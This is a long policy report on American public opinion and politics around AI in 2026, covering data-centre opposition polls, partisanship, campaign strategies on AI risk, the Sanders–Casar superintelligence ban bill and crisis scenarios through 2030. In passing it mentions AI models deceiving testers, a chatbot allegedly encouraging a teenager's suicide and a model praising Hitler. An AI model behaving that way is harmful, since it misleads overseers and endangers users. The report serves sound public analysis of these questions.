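| Quinnipiac, Pennsylvania voters | July 2026 | 74% |
| Quinnipiac, national | September 2026 | 72% |

The Gallup figure comes from *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026), which reports that 48% of respondents were strongly opposed. Annenberg's figures are lower than the others, probably because a quarter of its respondents neither supported nor opposed a data centre, while only 7% of Quinnipiac's national sample took no side. Annenberg's surveys are therefore better compared with each other, and the difference between 61% and 72% is not good evidence of a change over the summer.

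Bove (2026) reports in *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* that only 8% of data centre opponents live near one. But 76% of Pennsylvania voters were following news about data centres very or somewhat closely in Quinnipiac's July poll, according to the public radio station WPSU (2026).

### Whether the anger spread to AI

The attention to data centres could have made people more worried about AI itself. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* provides the best test, because Annenberg asked about both subjects in the spring and again in the summer, when it surveyed 1,320 people.

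| View | Spring 2026 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Opposes new data centres nearby | 49% | 61% |
| Expects AI's effect on the country to be negative | 42% | 39% |
| Thinks government has done too little to regulate AI | 68% | 68% |

Opposition to data centres rose by 12 points in four months, while general views of AI barely moved. Data centres were opposed by 60% of heavy AI users and 64% of people who never used AI, but only 29% of heavy users expected AI to harm the country, compared with 54% of those who never used it. Many people evidently dislike data centres without having a low opinion of AI.

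Another survey suggests that a building's purpose does matter. In August the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally favours the technology industry, asked 2,007 adults about several kinds of development. Its report, *Data centers are Americans’ least favored form of development*, says that most people supported building data centres for online banking or video streaming, but fewer supported building them to train AI. Offices for an AI laboratory also had less support than a data centre for banking, although people liked offices in general. An office uses little water and makes no noise, so at least part of the objection was to AI.

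Links to other issues may have raised AI's salience more than they raised concern about it. Boudreau (2026), in *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*, found in September that 16% of Americans named AI as a policy priority, more than double the share in December but still far below the cost of living. AI's favourability dropped sharply over the same period. The Annenberg surveys found no such change between spring and summer, so the drop may have come earlier or later, or the two questions may measure different things. Possible causes of AI's rise as a priority include data centres, new AI systems and the alarm about AI in Congress that September.

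Concern did grow about the harms that the data-centre campaigns described. A poll by AP-NORC and the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago, reported in PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026), found that Americans had become more worried over the past year about AI's effects on the environment. Campaigners should not assume that growing concern about AI's water use means growing concern about AI risk.

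### What the campaigns changed

The campaign against data centres produced results quickly. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a one-year moratorium on large new data centres. ABC News reports that 32 of the 34 winners of governors' races supported stronger regulation or restrictions, and 12 of them supported bans or moratoriums. *The Midterms’ Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, 2026) counts 47 local ballot measures to restrict data centres. It says in one place that 44 passed and in another that all but one did, with eight still undecided. About 266,000 people voted on these measures, or fewer than 6,000 per measure on average, so most of the places were small.

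The effect on congressional races is less clear. Newsweek rated members of Congress from AI sceptic to AI booster and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost were boosters. But Republicans in Congress were on average favourable to data centres, so this is weak evidence without the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats. Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, points to a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's 2nd district. However, Democrats won across the country that night, helped by an unpopular president and high prices, and ABC News says that data centres were not among most voters' top issues.

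The policies mostly concern money, land and water. Shapiro's rules set standards for electricity costs, water use and openness. In Congress, Republicans proposed the Ratepayer Protection Act to stop households from paying for grid upgrades that data centres need, but it failed. Neither measure would prevent a company from training a dangerous model.

Companies can also settle the grievance over data centres without changing anything about AI. Chalfant (2026), in *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds*, reports that support for statewide moratoriums falls when companies commit to paying the related electricity costs and reducing local environmental damage. Some partners in the campaign also want a different kind of data centre. Global Strategy Group's memo for the advocacy group Climate Power, *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026), urges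 officials to demand wind and solar power. If a developer offers to build a solar farm and cover the electricity costs, campaigners for AI safety rules could lose allies, and public anger could fade.

Moratoriums on data center construction are the main exception. Advanced AI needs enormous numbers of chips in buildings with enough power, so stopping construction widely enough could slow the development of the most capable systems. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium in December 2025, partly to give democracy time to catch up with the technology. A town's ban has much less effect, because the developer can build in the next county. Even a national ban would leave companies free to build abroad, and it would apply to computers that run a hospital's records as well as those that train frontier models.

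In a June survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, 57% opposed a local data centre with no AI-specific rules. Opposition fell to 38% when the proposal included safety guardrails, according to *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached*. The result should be treated with caution because it comes from an advocacy group, and almost any reassuring condition might have reduced opposition, as free electricity upgrades and solar power did elsewhere. Counties also have few staff who could judge whether a model is safe, so a state or federal agency would have to enforce such a condition.

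Jobs were a smaller campaign theme, although many people worry about them. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seven in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Job losses are harder to trace to AI and have no obvious remedy, whereas candidates could blame a power bill on a particular data center and promise to make its owner pay. Policies to retrain or compensate workers would not address catastrophic risks.

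### Immigration

AI enters the immigration debate mainly through enforcement. Immigration and Customs Enforcement has paid the software company Palantir to build a system that combines data on people it may deport, and its agents have used a phone app that identifies people by their faces. Critics say these tools let the government track huge numbers of people, including citizens, and that the tools make mistakes that are hard to challenge. They mostly want limits on government surveillance. Those limits are relevant to one serious AI risk, a state using AI to control its population, but not to accidents, cyberattacks or loss of control over AI.

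The other link is the dispute over H-1B visas, which let American companies hire skilled foreign workers. In December 2024 Donald Trump chose the Indian-born investor Sriram Krishnan as an adviser on AI, and activists who wanted less immigration attacked the choice. Elon Musk defended the visas, while Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist, denounced them as a way for technology companies to avoid hiring Americans. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications. The fee may affect where AI researchers work, but it sets no safety requirements for AI.

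There is little evidence that immigration draws attention to AI, and the clearest test in the 2026 polls is evidence against it. After federal agents shot two citizens in Minneapolis, mentions of immigration in Gallup's poll doubled, but mentions of technology stayed below 0.5%. The wider public paid far more attention to the people who were shot than to the agents' software. Surveillance technology may have become better known among activists and lawyers, but they would be too few to show up in such a poll.

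### Children, schools and political bias

Stories about children and chatbots are the clearest case of an everyday harm leading people to look up AI regulation. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that searches for "AI regulation" had been near zero until such stories became prominent late that month. Earlier warnings from scientists and company heads produced no comparable rise. Search data cannot show how long the interest lasted or what sort of regulation people had in mind.

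The issue led to a California law within weeks. The law, enacted in October 2025, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind children that they are talking to a machine. It establishes that a developer is responsible for how its system behaves, a principle that rules on more dangerous systems would also need. It does not cover biological weapons or systems that escape human control. Children's safety has support in both parties, so it is less likely than most culture disputes to make AI a partisan subject.

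Disputes about AI in schools are less connected to AI risk. Parents and teachers argue about cheating and whether pupils still learn to think for themselves, and schools can address most of these worries with rules about homework and devices. The Trump administration, meanwhile, has encouraged schools to teach with AI since an executive order in April 2025. In the Annenberg survey, education was among the least negative of the 13 areas in which people judged AI's likely effects. Those expecting harm outnumbered those expecting benefit by 11 points, compared with 50 for children's safety online.

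Alleged political bias in AI models has divided the parties more. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini model from generating pictures of people after it produced racially diverse images of Nazi soldiers, which conservatives took as proof of a left-wing slant. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only models that met a standard of ideological neutrality. The same month Grok, a model made by Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler in posts on the social network X, and the loudest criticism came from the left.

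Both incidents raise the question of whether developers can reliably control how their models behave, which is central to AI risk. But the political argument was mostly about whose opinions the models should reflect. The resulting policy assumes that a company can make its model neutral if it wants to, and it adds no test for deception, dangerous knowledge or resistance to human control.

### Whether one AI worry displaces another

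Some critics have long argued that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does today. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this claim in three online experiments, which they reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

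Participants were randomly assigned to four groups. One read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how great their impact would be. The table shows how ratings in the existential-risk group differed from the control group's. The p-values are adjusted for the large number of tests, and those below 0.05 count as significant.

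| What participants rated | Scale | Study | Difference | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | 1 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | 3 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | 3 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | 1 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
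| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven results on immediate harm points towards distraction. It narrowly missed statistical significance, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. The only significant result is an increase in concern, which suggests that a frightening story about the future may make people slightly more worried about AI in general.

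The experiment measured concern, not salience, because every question named the harm participants had to rate. It also measured their opinions right after they read the headlines. An editor with room for one AI story, or a foundation with one grant, may still have to choose between the two kinds of risk. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point in its review of the evidence and lists funding, expertise and regulators' attention among the open questions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the distraction argument largely unsupported in policy and public debate as well, because attention to present harms has held steady or grown alongside talk of extinction.

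For campaigners who want to use present harms to build concern about catastrophe, the effect of stories about present harms on concern about existential risk matters more than the reverse. Hoes and Gilardi tested only whether existential-risk stories reduce concern about present harms, and their article doesn't estimate the other effect. Another researcher could calculate it from their public data, since one group read only about immediate risks and participants in the third study rated existential risks too.

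Polls give rough, indirect evidence of whether near-term disputes displace concern about AI risk. In the Annenberg surveys, a surge of opposition to data centres neither raised nor lowered general worry about AI. In September, after months of advertisements about electricity bills, Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. The issue of electricity bills had not eliminated that worry, but a single poll cannot show whether it had weakened or strengthened it.

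### How partisan AI has become

American voters have not yet divided by party over AI as they have over climate change. In July, Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026) asked 3,554 adults which party they agreed with on each of 12 subjects for *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*. AI was the only subject on which a majority chose neither party.

| Policy area | Democrats | Republicans | Neither |
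|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 22% | 23% | 51% |
| Budget deficit | 33% | 31% | 33% |
| Use of military force | 35% | 36% | 27% |
| Environment and climate | 44% | 30% | 24% |
| Immigration | 36% | 41% | 21% |

Polls in September conflicted on which party led on AI. A New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small edge, while Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reported that independents sided with Democrats on the issue. The questions probably differed, and many respondents may have known little about what either party proposed. In the Quinnipiac poll, 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails, so either party could have taken a popular position by supporting them.

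Politicians are more divided than voters, at least about data centres. On Newsweek's scale from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster), Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97. The parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. Among voters, the Annenberg survey found that 69% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans opposed a data centre nearby. Charles Franklin, who runs the Marquette Law School poll in Wisconsin, told Pluribus News that data centres "don't have a partisan friend".

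Opposition to data centres may become more partisan. Democrats spent most of the money on these advertisements, won the election and will now write many of the rules, while Trump told communities that refusing data centres would leave them "backwards and poor". If Republican voters come to see opposition to data centres as a Democratic cause, some may see AI safety rules the same way, though the parties in Congress are still close on those rules.

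### Broad coalitions or a narrow focus

Campaigners disagree about whether to use these popular grievances to draw attention to AI risk. Trippenbach and colleagues make the most detailed case for doing so. They argue that warnings of extinction fail because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They propose talking about jobs and children instead. They work for a campaign agency and two groups concerned with AI's risks, so they have a practical interest in the answer.

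To test their argument, they asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. There were 18 messages on six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best overall, and those about children did well among almost everyone. Existential risk came last overall and was worst or second-worst in most groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

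This method compares messages with each other, so a low score means that people preferred the others, not that the message had no effect. Participants predicted their own behaviour, and nobody checked whether they signed anything. In the same project's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain, which casts doubt on how far the winning theme would lead to political action. Most importantly, the experiment did not test whether people who act out of concern for jobs or children go on to support controls on catastrophic risk.

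Others favour broad coalitions for different reasons. Slade and colleagues, writing for the left-wing outlet More Perfect Union, concluded from the midterms that politicians must regulate data centres "or lose hard". They see AI as part of a wider fight against the power of technology companies. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* that worries about AI tend to reinforce one another, and cites Hoes and Gilardi's results as evidence.

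Other groups talk about catastrophe directly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has studied the dangers of advanced AI for two decades, said in its 2024 communications strategy that it aimed to persuade major powers to stop developing frontier systems and would say so bluntly. ControlAI, a campaign group founded by Andrea Miotti, briefs legislators one at a time on the risk of extinction. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. Neither group needs most voters to name AI as the country's top problem, as long as officials are willing to act before voters demand it.

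Direct warnings can also change minds in some settings. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March and found that attendees' views on existential risk shifted over the evening. People who choose to attend such a talk are unusually willing to listen, so the result applies more to briefings and lectures than to television advertisements.

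A narrow demand can attract supporters who disagree on most other issues. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Signatories included Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who had been President Obama's national security adviser, although they agreed on very little else.

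The events of 2026 support using the broad strategy to get attention and the narrow one to choose policy. Two thirds of Americans already thought the government was doing too little about AI before the summer's protests, so campaigners needed to give politicians a reason to act more than they needed to raise public concern. Data centres provided that reason, but the rules that followed were about bills and water because that was what people had demanded. Wisconsin's incoming governor, David Crowley, was already considering making developers disclose their water and energy use. A group that wanted disclosure of safety testing would have to get it into the same legislation, and would need enough expertise to draft it before public anger faded.

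## How crises through 2030 could change attention to AI

Campaigners can plan around the elections, legislative sessions and legal deadlines of the next four years. Recessions and wars don't have set dates, but campaigners can estimate how often such crises happen and how each would affect attention to AI.

### The calendar from 2027 to 2030

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2027 | The 120th Congress meets; AI safety laws take effect in New York and Illinois |
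| During 2027 | Switzerland hosts the next global AI summit; the United Nations holds a dialogue on AI governance in New York |
| August 2027 | General-purpose models released before August 2025 have to comply with the EU's AI Act |
| December 2027 | The EU's postponed rules for high-risk systems start to apply |
| Early 2028 | US presidential primaries begin |
| August 2028 | EU rules start for AI built into products such as medical devices |
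| 7 November 2028 | US presidential and congressional elections |
| January 2029 | A new Congress and a new president take office |
| June 2029 | European Parliament elections |
| August 2029 | The European Commission's review of the AI Act is due |
| 5 November 2030 | US midterm elections |

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. From January they will decide which bills get votes and which company heads have to testify, as Gioino notes in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (2026). But Donald Trump can veto bills until he leaves office in January 2029. Until then, a crisis could easily change what Congress holds hearings about, but changing the law would require support from Trump or from enough Republicans to override a veto.

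Congress also has limited time for hearings. Robert Garcia, who expects to lead the House Oversight Committee, said "Lawyer up" on election night, warning of planned investigations into the Trump family's businesses. Congress will probably have to raise the federal borrowing limit in 2027, in addition to passing the yearly spending bills. Presidential candidates usually start declaring in the spring of the year before an election, so the first half of 2027 may be the best time for a complicated AI bill.

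### The Sanders–Casar bill

The most far-reaching AI bill awaiting the new Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or AI that can plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". The bill would ban anyone from developing or deploying either kind. Individuals who broke the ban would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty".

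The bill would also pause work on advanced AI until a new cabinet-level department had set safety rules. Developers would have to submit plans to the department before building a system and get its approval before releasing it. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the ban extends to "precursor" traits, including a system's ability to deceive humans, help design weapons of mass destruction or modify its own functions. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised the sponsors but said it preferred a more measured approach.

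On 2 December 2026 Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency and again called for a pause and a ban. *Sen. Bernie Sanders will declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026) describes a political playbook centred on human survival. The speech had no legal effect, because only a president can formally declare an emergency. His bill has been in the Senate Commerce Committee since September and will expire with this Congress, so he plans to reintroduce it in January. He is due to chair the committee on health, education and labour, which will let him hold hearings on AI and jobs, but he will still need the Commerce Committee to advance his bill.

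Sanders also used the anger about data centres. Giella's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* reports that voters had passed 46 of 47 measures restricting them, which Sanders called "an unmistakable message". Because those votes were only about data centres, a Politico poll that Giella cites is more relevant to a ban on superintelligence. It found that about two in three Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

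Casar has a narrower aim for the next Congress. In November, the magazine *Reason* reported that he had made it a priority to ban recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI). Representative Ro Khanna had already planned a bill to ban it temporarily, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026). The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* proposes a special committee of both chambers to handle automated AI research, so that the issue would not have to pass through many committees.

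Birenbaum (2026), in *Greg Casar lays out progressive agenda for Democratic majority*, reports that Casar will again lead the Congressional Progressive Caucus, which has more than 100 members, and will meet the incoming Speaker, Hakeem Jeffries, every week. Those meetings could get a bill onto the floor, but 100 members are fewer than half of the 218 needed to pass it.

### How often these crises happen

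A crude way to forecast crises is to assume that they will keep happening at their past average rate. If a type of crisis has happened n times in T years, the chance of at least one in the next four years is then 1 − e^(−4n/T).

| New crisis | Past cases | Chance in 2027–2030 |
|---|---|---|
| US recession, long record | 12 since 1948 | 46% |
| US recession, recent record | 4 since the end of 1982 | 30% |
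| Large US military campaign in the Middle East | 4 since 1990 (1991, 2003, 2014, 2026) | 35% |
| Taiwan Strait crisis | 4 since 1949 (1954, 1958, 1995, 2022) | 19% |

If these crises were independent of one another, the chance of avoiding a new one would be about three in four in any single year and about a third over all four years. They aren't fully independent, since a war can cause a recession by raising oil prices.

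Economists were less worried about the next year or two than the long record suggests they should be. *November Survey of Professional Forecasters on GDP Growth* (Chinn, 2026) reports forecasts of continued growth and a low probability of contraction. When the *Financial Times* and the University of Chicago's Booth School surveyed macroeconomists at the end of November, the most common answer for the start of the next recession was 2029 or later. *FT-Booth Survey* (Econbrowser, 2026) adds that the most likely cause of a recession was a collapse in AI spending.

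Others were gloomier. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, saw an economy late in its cycle with growing hidden risks, according to Pringle's *The seeds of the next recession are being sown* (2026). In October, households put the chance of higher unemployment within a year at 45.3% on average, the highest since April 2020 (EconoTimes' *U.S. Households Put 45.3% Odds on Rising Unemployment, Highest Since April 2020*). These expectations matter even though households are poor forecasters of recessions, because people who fear for their jobs already have less attention to spare.

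The Middle East figure is probably too low, since the United States and Iran had still not settled their war in October 2026. The Taiwan figure is too high if the question is about invasion, because none of the four crises became a war for the main island. The 2022 crisis consisted of Chinese military exercises after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taipei. In February 2023 the CIA director, William Burns, said that Xi Jinping had told his forces to be ready to invade by 2027, but that this did not mean Xi had decided to invade.

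Immigration is the most likely of these issues to surge in the polls again. In at least four of the past nine years (2018, 2019, 2024 and 2026), there was a month when at least 20% of Americans named it as the top problem. Attention can rise even when arrivals don't, as it did after the Minneapolis shootings. Arrivals rose after the change of president in 2021, and a new president could relax border policy in 2029.

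### A recession unrelated to AI

If an oil shock or high interest rates caused a recession while AI companies kept spending, layoffs and business failures would take up much of the general news. AI companies would still release systems, but many stories about AI would focus on jobs, because employers would be cutting staff while buying software that does some of the same work.

In a recession, people would probably blame AI for more unemployment than it caused. Economists at the Federal Reserve found that AI had only small and mixed effects on the labour market, in work they mostly completed by June 2026 (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, 2026). But a laid-off accountant can't easily tell whether the recession or a chatbot caused the layoff. Public attention to AI might therefore hold steady while attention to catastrophic risk fell.

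Even AI as an issue could get fewer mentions in unprompted polls, since someone who has lost a job to AI may answer "unemployment". If mentions of technology fell as fast as mentions of healthcare did in early 2008, they would drop from 1% to about 0.6%, which Gallup would still publish as 1%. Concern about AI could also fall, as concern about climate change seems to have after 2008.

In a recession, Congress would turn to stimulus. In 2009 it passed the Recovery Act less than a month after President Obama took office, and unemployment benefits and help for states would again be hard to put off. The AI bills most likely to pass would offer retraining or require companies to report layoffs. States would have trouble filling the gap on AI safety this time. Nearly all of them have to balance their budgets, so the agencies enforcing new AI safety laws could lose staff just as the first reports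 and audits came in.

The recession might be short. The 2001 recession lasted eight months and the 2020 recession lasted two. But after a severe recession like that of 2007–2009, attention to AI could take years to return.

### A collapse in AI investment

If AI investment collapsed, the sums involved are large enough that AI would dominate the news, but mostly as a financial story. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that the American buildout would require investment averaging 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share of the economy than the railway boom took. Capital spending by five big technology companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow for the first time in 2026. These companies increasingly pay for data centres through leases, joint ventures and private lenders, which makes it harder to see who would bear the losses.

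The damage to the wider economy may be smaller than these sums suggest. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate how much the boom had added to American GDP by the third quarter of 2026. Data-centre investment above its earlier trend had reached 1.3% of GDP, but Furman assumed that three quarters of it went on imports, which do not add to American output, so he estimated that it had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. When he included the boom in share prices, which makes shareholders richer and more willing to spend, he estimated that the two effects together had raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by 0.3 percentage points.

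If the boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the following year and a quarter of a point the year after. Furman calls this "nothing resembling a recession". Large banks expected growth of 1.9% to 2.5% in 2027, according to a summary of Bloomberg's reporting in 凤凰网's *华尔街集体预警* (2026). Subtracting half a point from those forecasts would still leave growth of 1.4% to 2%.

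The model may understate the danger. Furman's *What If?*, an accompanying page on the simulations, says the model has important limitations in handling the financial system and tends to show small responses to shocks. A collapse would be much worse if lenders failed, and Van Nieuwerburgh sees risk building among lenders. The economists in the Booth survey don't necessarily disagree with Furman. They named the most likely cause of a recession if one happens, and a collapse in AI spending could be the most likely cause without being likely to produce one.

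The forecasting firm Capital Economics expected AI investment to slow in 2027 and fall in 2028, dragging down GDP, according to Ma's *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year* (2026). It thought a recession was unlikely if demand for AI services held up (EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession*). The fall would come during a presidential campaign, and candidates would argue about bailouts, pension losses and who had profited.

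After past crashes, Congress regulated what had visibly gone wrong. Technology shares peaked in March 2000, and in July 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act on company accounts. It passed the Dodd–Frank Act on banks 22 months after Lehman Brothers failed. If AI investment collapsed in early 2028 and the delay were similar, Congress would pass a law between late 2029 and mid-2030. The law would probably cover lending and disclosure to investors, though safety reporting could be added if supporters had the text ready.

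The effect of a crash on AI risk is hard to predict. Companies would have less money for lobbying and for training new systems, and angry voters would want someone to punish. But a crash would also encourage people to dismiss warnings about superintelligence as sales talk. Internet use kept growing after the crash of 2000, and AI systems could likewise keep improving while the public lost interest in what they might do.

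### A major war in which AI is prominent

AI could be far more visible in the next large war than it was in the 2026 war with Iran. Drones might choose targets without a human operator, or an AI-assisted strike might kill hundreds of civilians. A war over Taiwan would involve AI from the beginning, since factories there make most of the world's advanced chips. Such a war could also cut off the supply of those chips and cause AI investment to collapse.

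During a war, reporters would cover autonomous weapons, cyberattacks and faked videos. These stories would have the victims and pictures that AI risk usually lacks. Reporters would have much less room for AI risks outside the war, such as a laboratory's finding that a model had deceived its testers.

Zhu's formula for the share of salience at which an issue settles can show how these effects might balance. Every input in the table is an assumption. AI risk begins with 5% of coverage, and news about it is a quarter as effective at drawing people's attention to the issue as news about rival issues is for theirs (b/c = 0.25). The war then halves coverage of AI risk.

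| Situation | Share of coverage | b/c | Resulting salience | People in a poll of 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the war | 5% | 0.25 | 1.3% | 16 |
| War, coverage no more persuasive | 2.5% | 0.25 | 0.6% | 8 |
| War, coverage twice as persuasive | 2.5% | 0.50 | 1.3% | 15 |
| War, coverage three times as persuasive | 2.5% | 0.75 | 1.9% | 23 |

The last row is calculated as 0.75 × 0.025 ÷ (0.75 × 0.025 + 0.975). If coverage halves, stories have to become slightly more than twice as persuasive to keep salience unchanged. Better slogans are unlikely to achieve that, because the most-cited climate messages moved attitudes by only a few points, but a shocking event might. Even then, allowing for Gallup's weighting, it would take about six months of polls on each side to distinguish 1.9% from 1.3%.

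People newly worried about AI would mostly be worried about weapons. Congress could respond by spending more on AI as easily as by limiting it. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, the United States set up NASA and the defence research agency now called DARPA within a year. President Trump already describes AI as a race, telling the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Congress could add money for military AI to the yearly defence bill with little debate.

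Governments have also agreed on limits after a frightening crisis. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 led within ten months to a hotline between Washington and Moscow and a treaty banning most nuclear tests. After the gas attacks of the First World War, by contrast, governments did not sign a ban on using chemical weapons until 1925. One reason the 1963 agreements came quickly is that diplomats had been negotiating over tests for years. Negotiators on AI would similarly need to have inspection methods ready before a war made leaders want them.

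Public attention to a war tends to last longer when the country's own soldiers are dying. Mentions of the Iran war in Napolitan's surveys fell by half within months, whereas a quarter of Americans still named Iraq almost five years after that invasion. A war over Taiwan with heavy American losses would probably hold attention longer, as Iraq did.

### A quiet period

AI risk would have its best chance of regular news coverage in a quiet period. Eisensee and Strömberg found that borderline stories benefit most from slow news, and most reports on AI risk are borderline. A worrying test result might then lead the technology page or even the evening bulletin. The public would also hear most about loss of control and other risks that do not depend on a war or an economic crash.

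Living costs would still compete with AI for attention. NABE's September *Economic Policy Survey* (2026) found that nearly 95% of the business economists surveyed did not expect inflation to return to the Federal Reserve's 2% target before the second half of 2027. The World Economic Forum's *Chief Economists' Outlook* (2026) describes persistent cost-of-living pressures in most regions. Even without a new crisis, Americans would keep naming prices and poor government ahead of AI. A rise from 1% to 3% or 4% in Gallup's technology category over two years would be a large gain and is not guaranteed.

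Environmentalists had a similar opportunity between the hot summer of 1988 and August 1990, when Iraq invaded Kuwait just as an American recession was beginning. With no large new crisis at home, Congress wrote a major clean air law, which President Bush signed in November 1990. The law dealt with smog and acid rain, on which members had been drafting bills for a decade, but did little about global warming, the newer subject that had caused much of the excitement.

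AI risk could have about two quiet years, or perhaps only one, judging by the base rates. The bills closest to passing when a quiet year began would benefit most. Requirements to publish safety plans, which several states have already enacted, would therefore have an advantage over a new department or a ban. Congress also couldn't blame a crisis for delay in a quiet year, so continued inaction would be stronger evidence of disagreement and the president's opposition.

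### Why AI may not follow past patterns

Climate campaigners had to wait for hot weather or a conference to get back into the news, but AI companies create news much more often. On the day Sanders announced his bill in September 2026, OpenAI released a model that its president said might qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Such releases would continue during a foreign war, and each would give a senator or campaigner a reason to comment.

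More than a billion people use AI, so many could see for themselves that it had changed. A user who watches a program finish a day's work in minutes may draw conclusions about jobs or the technology's future, even if the news is entirely about something else.

AI's place in the economy may matter most to how much attention it gets. Spending on data centres and their equipment was about 2.5% of American GDP in 2026, or roughly $840 billion a year, by Furman's figures. Seven companies closely involved in building them accounted for about two fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT appeared. Economic reporters therefore have to cover AI, but few had to cover climate change during the pandemic. If these reporters linked AI to a recession in 2028, some worries about AI might grow, as worry about the recession did in Zhu's study.

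AI may not hold public attention, because people get used to almost anything. Americans thought a great deal about nuclear war around 1962, but after the test ban the subject faded from public debate until the early 1980s, even though the superpowers kept building missiles. Using AI every day without harm gives people a reason to feel safe, and a tenth model release is less exciting than the first. More frequent news could make people lose interest sooner.

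AI as an issue will probably stay prominent through any of these crises because it affects work, share prices and electricity bills. Attention to AI risk is more likely to fall, because most news about the industry and most everyday use of AI have little to do with risk.

### Signs to watch

Analysts can use published figures to tell which of the four scenarios is developing. The thresholds below are rough and based mainly on the 2026 readings.

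| Scenario | Economic or military sign | Sign in the polls and news | Sign in Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recession unrelated to AI | Average unemployment over three months rises half a point above its low of the past year, while AI capital spending still grows | More than 45% name an economic problem in Gallup's poll | Stimulus and benefit bills displace scheduled business |
| AI investment collapse | Capital spending by the largest technology companies falls for two quarters in a row | AI stories mention debt and losses more often than safety | Finance committees hold more AI hearings than commerce committees |
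| War with prominent AI | US forces take part in a conflict lasting over a month, with confirmed use of autonomous weapons | More than 15% name the war; stories on military AI outnumber those on other AI risks | The defence bill adds money for military AI, or limits on it |
| Quiet period | None of the above for six months | War and economic mentions stay at or below their July 2026 levels of 3% and 28% | A general AI safety bill gets several days of floor debate |

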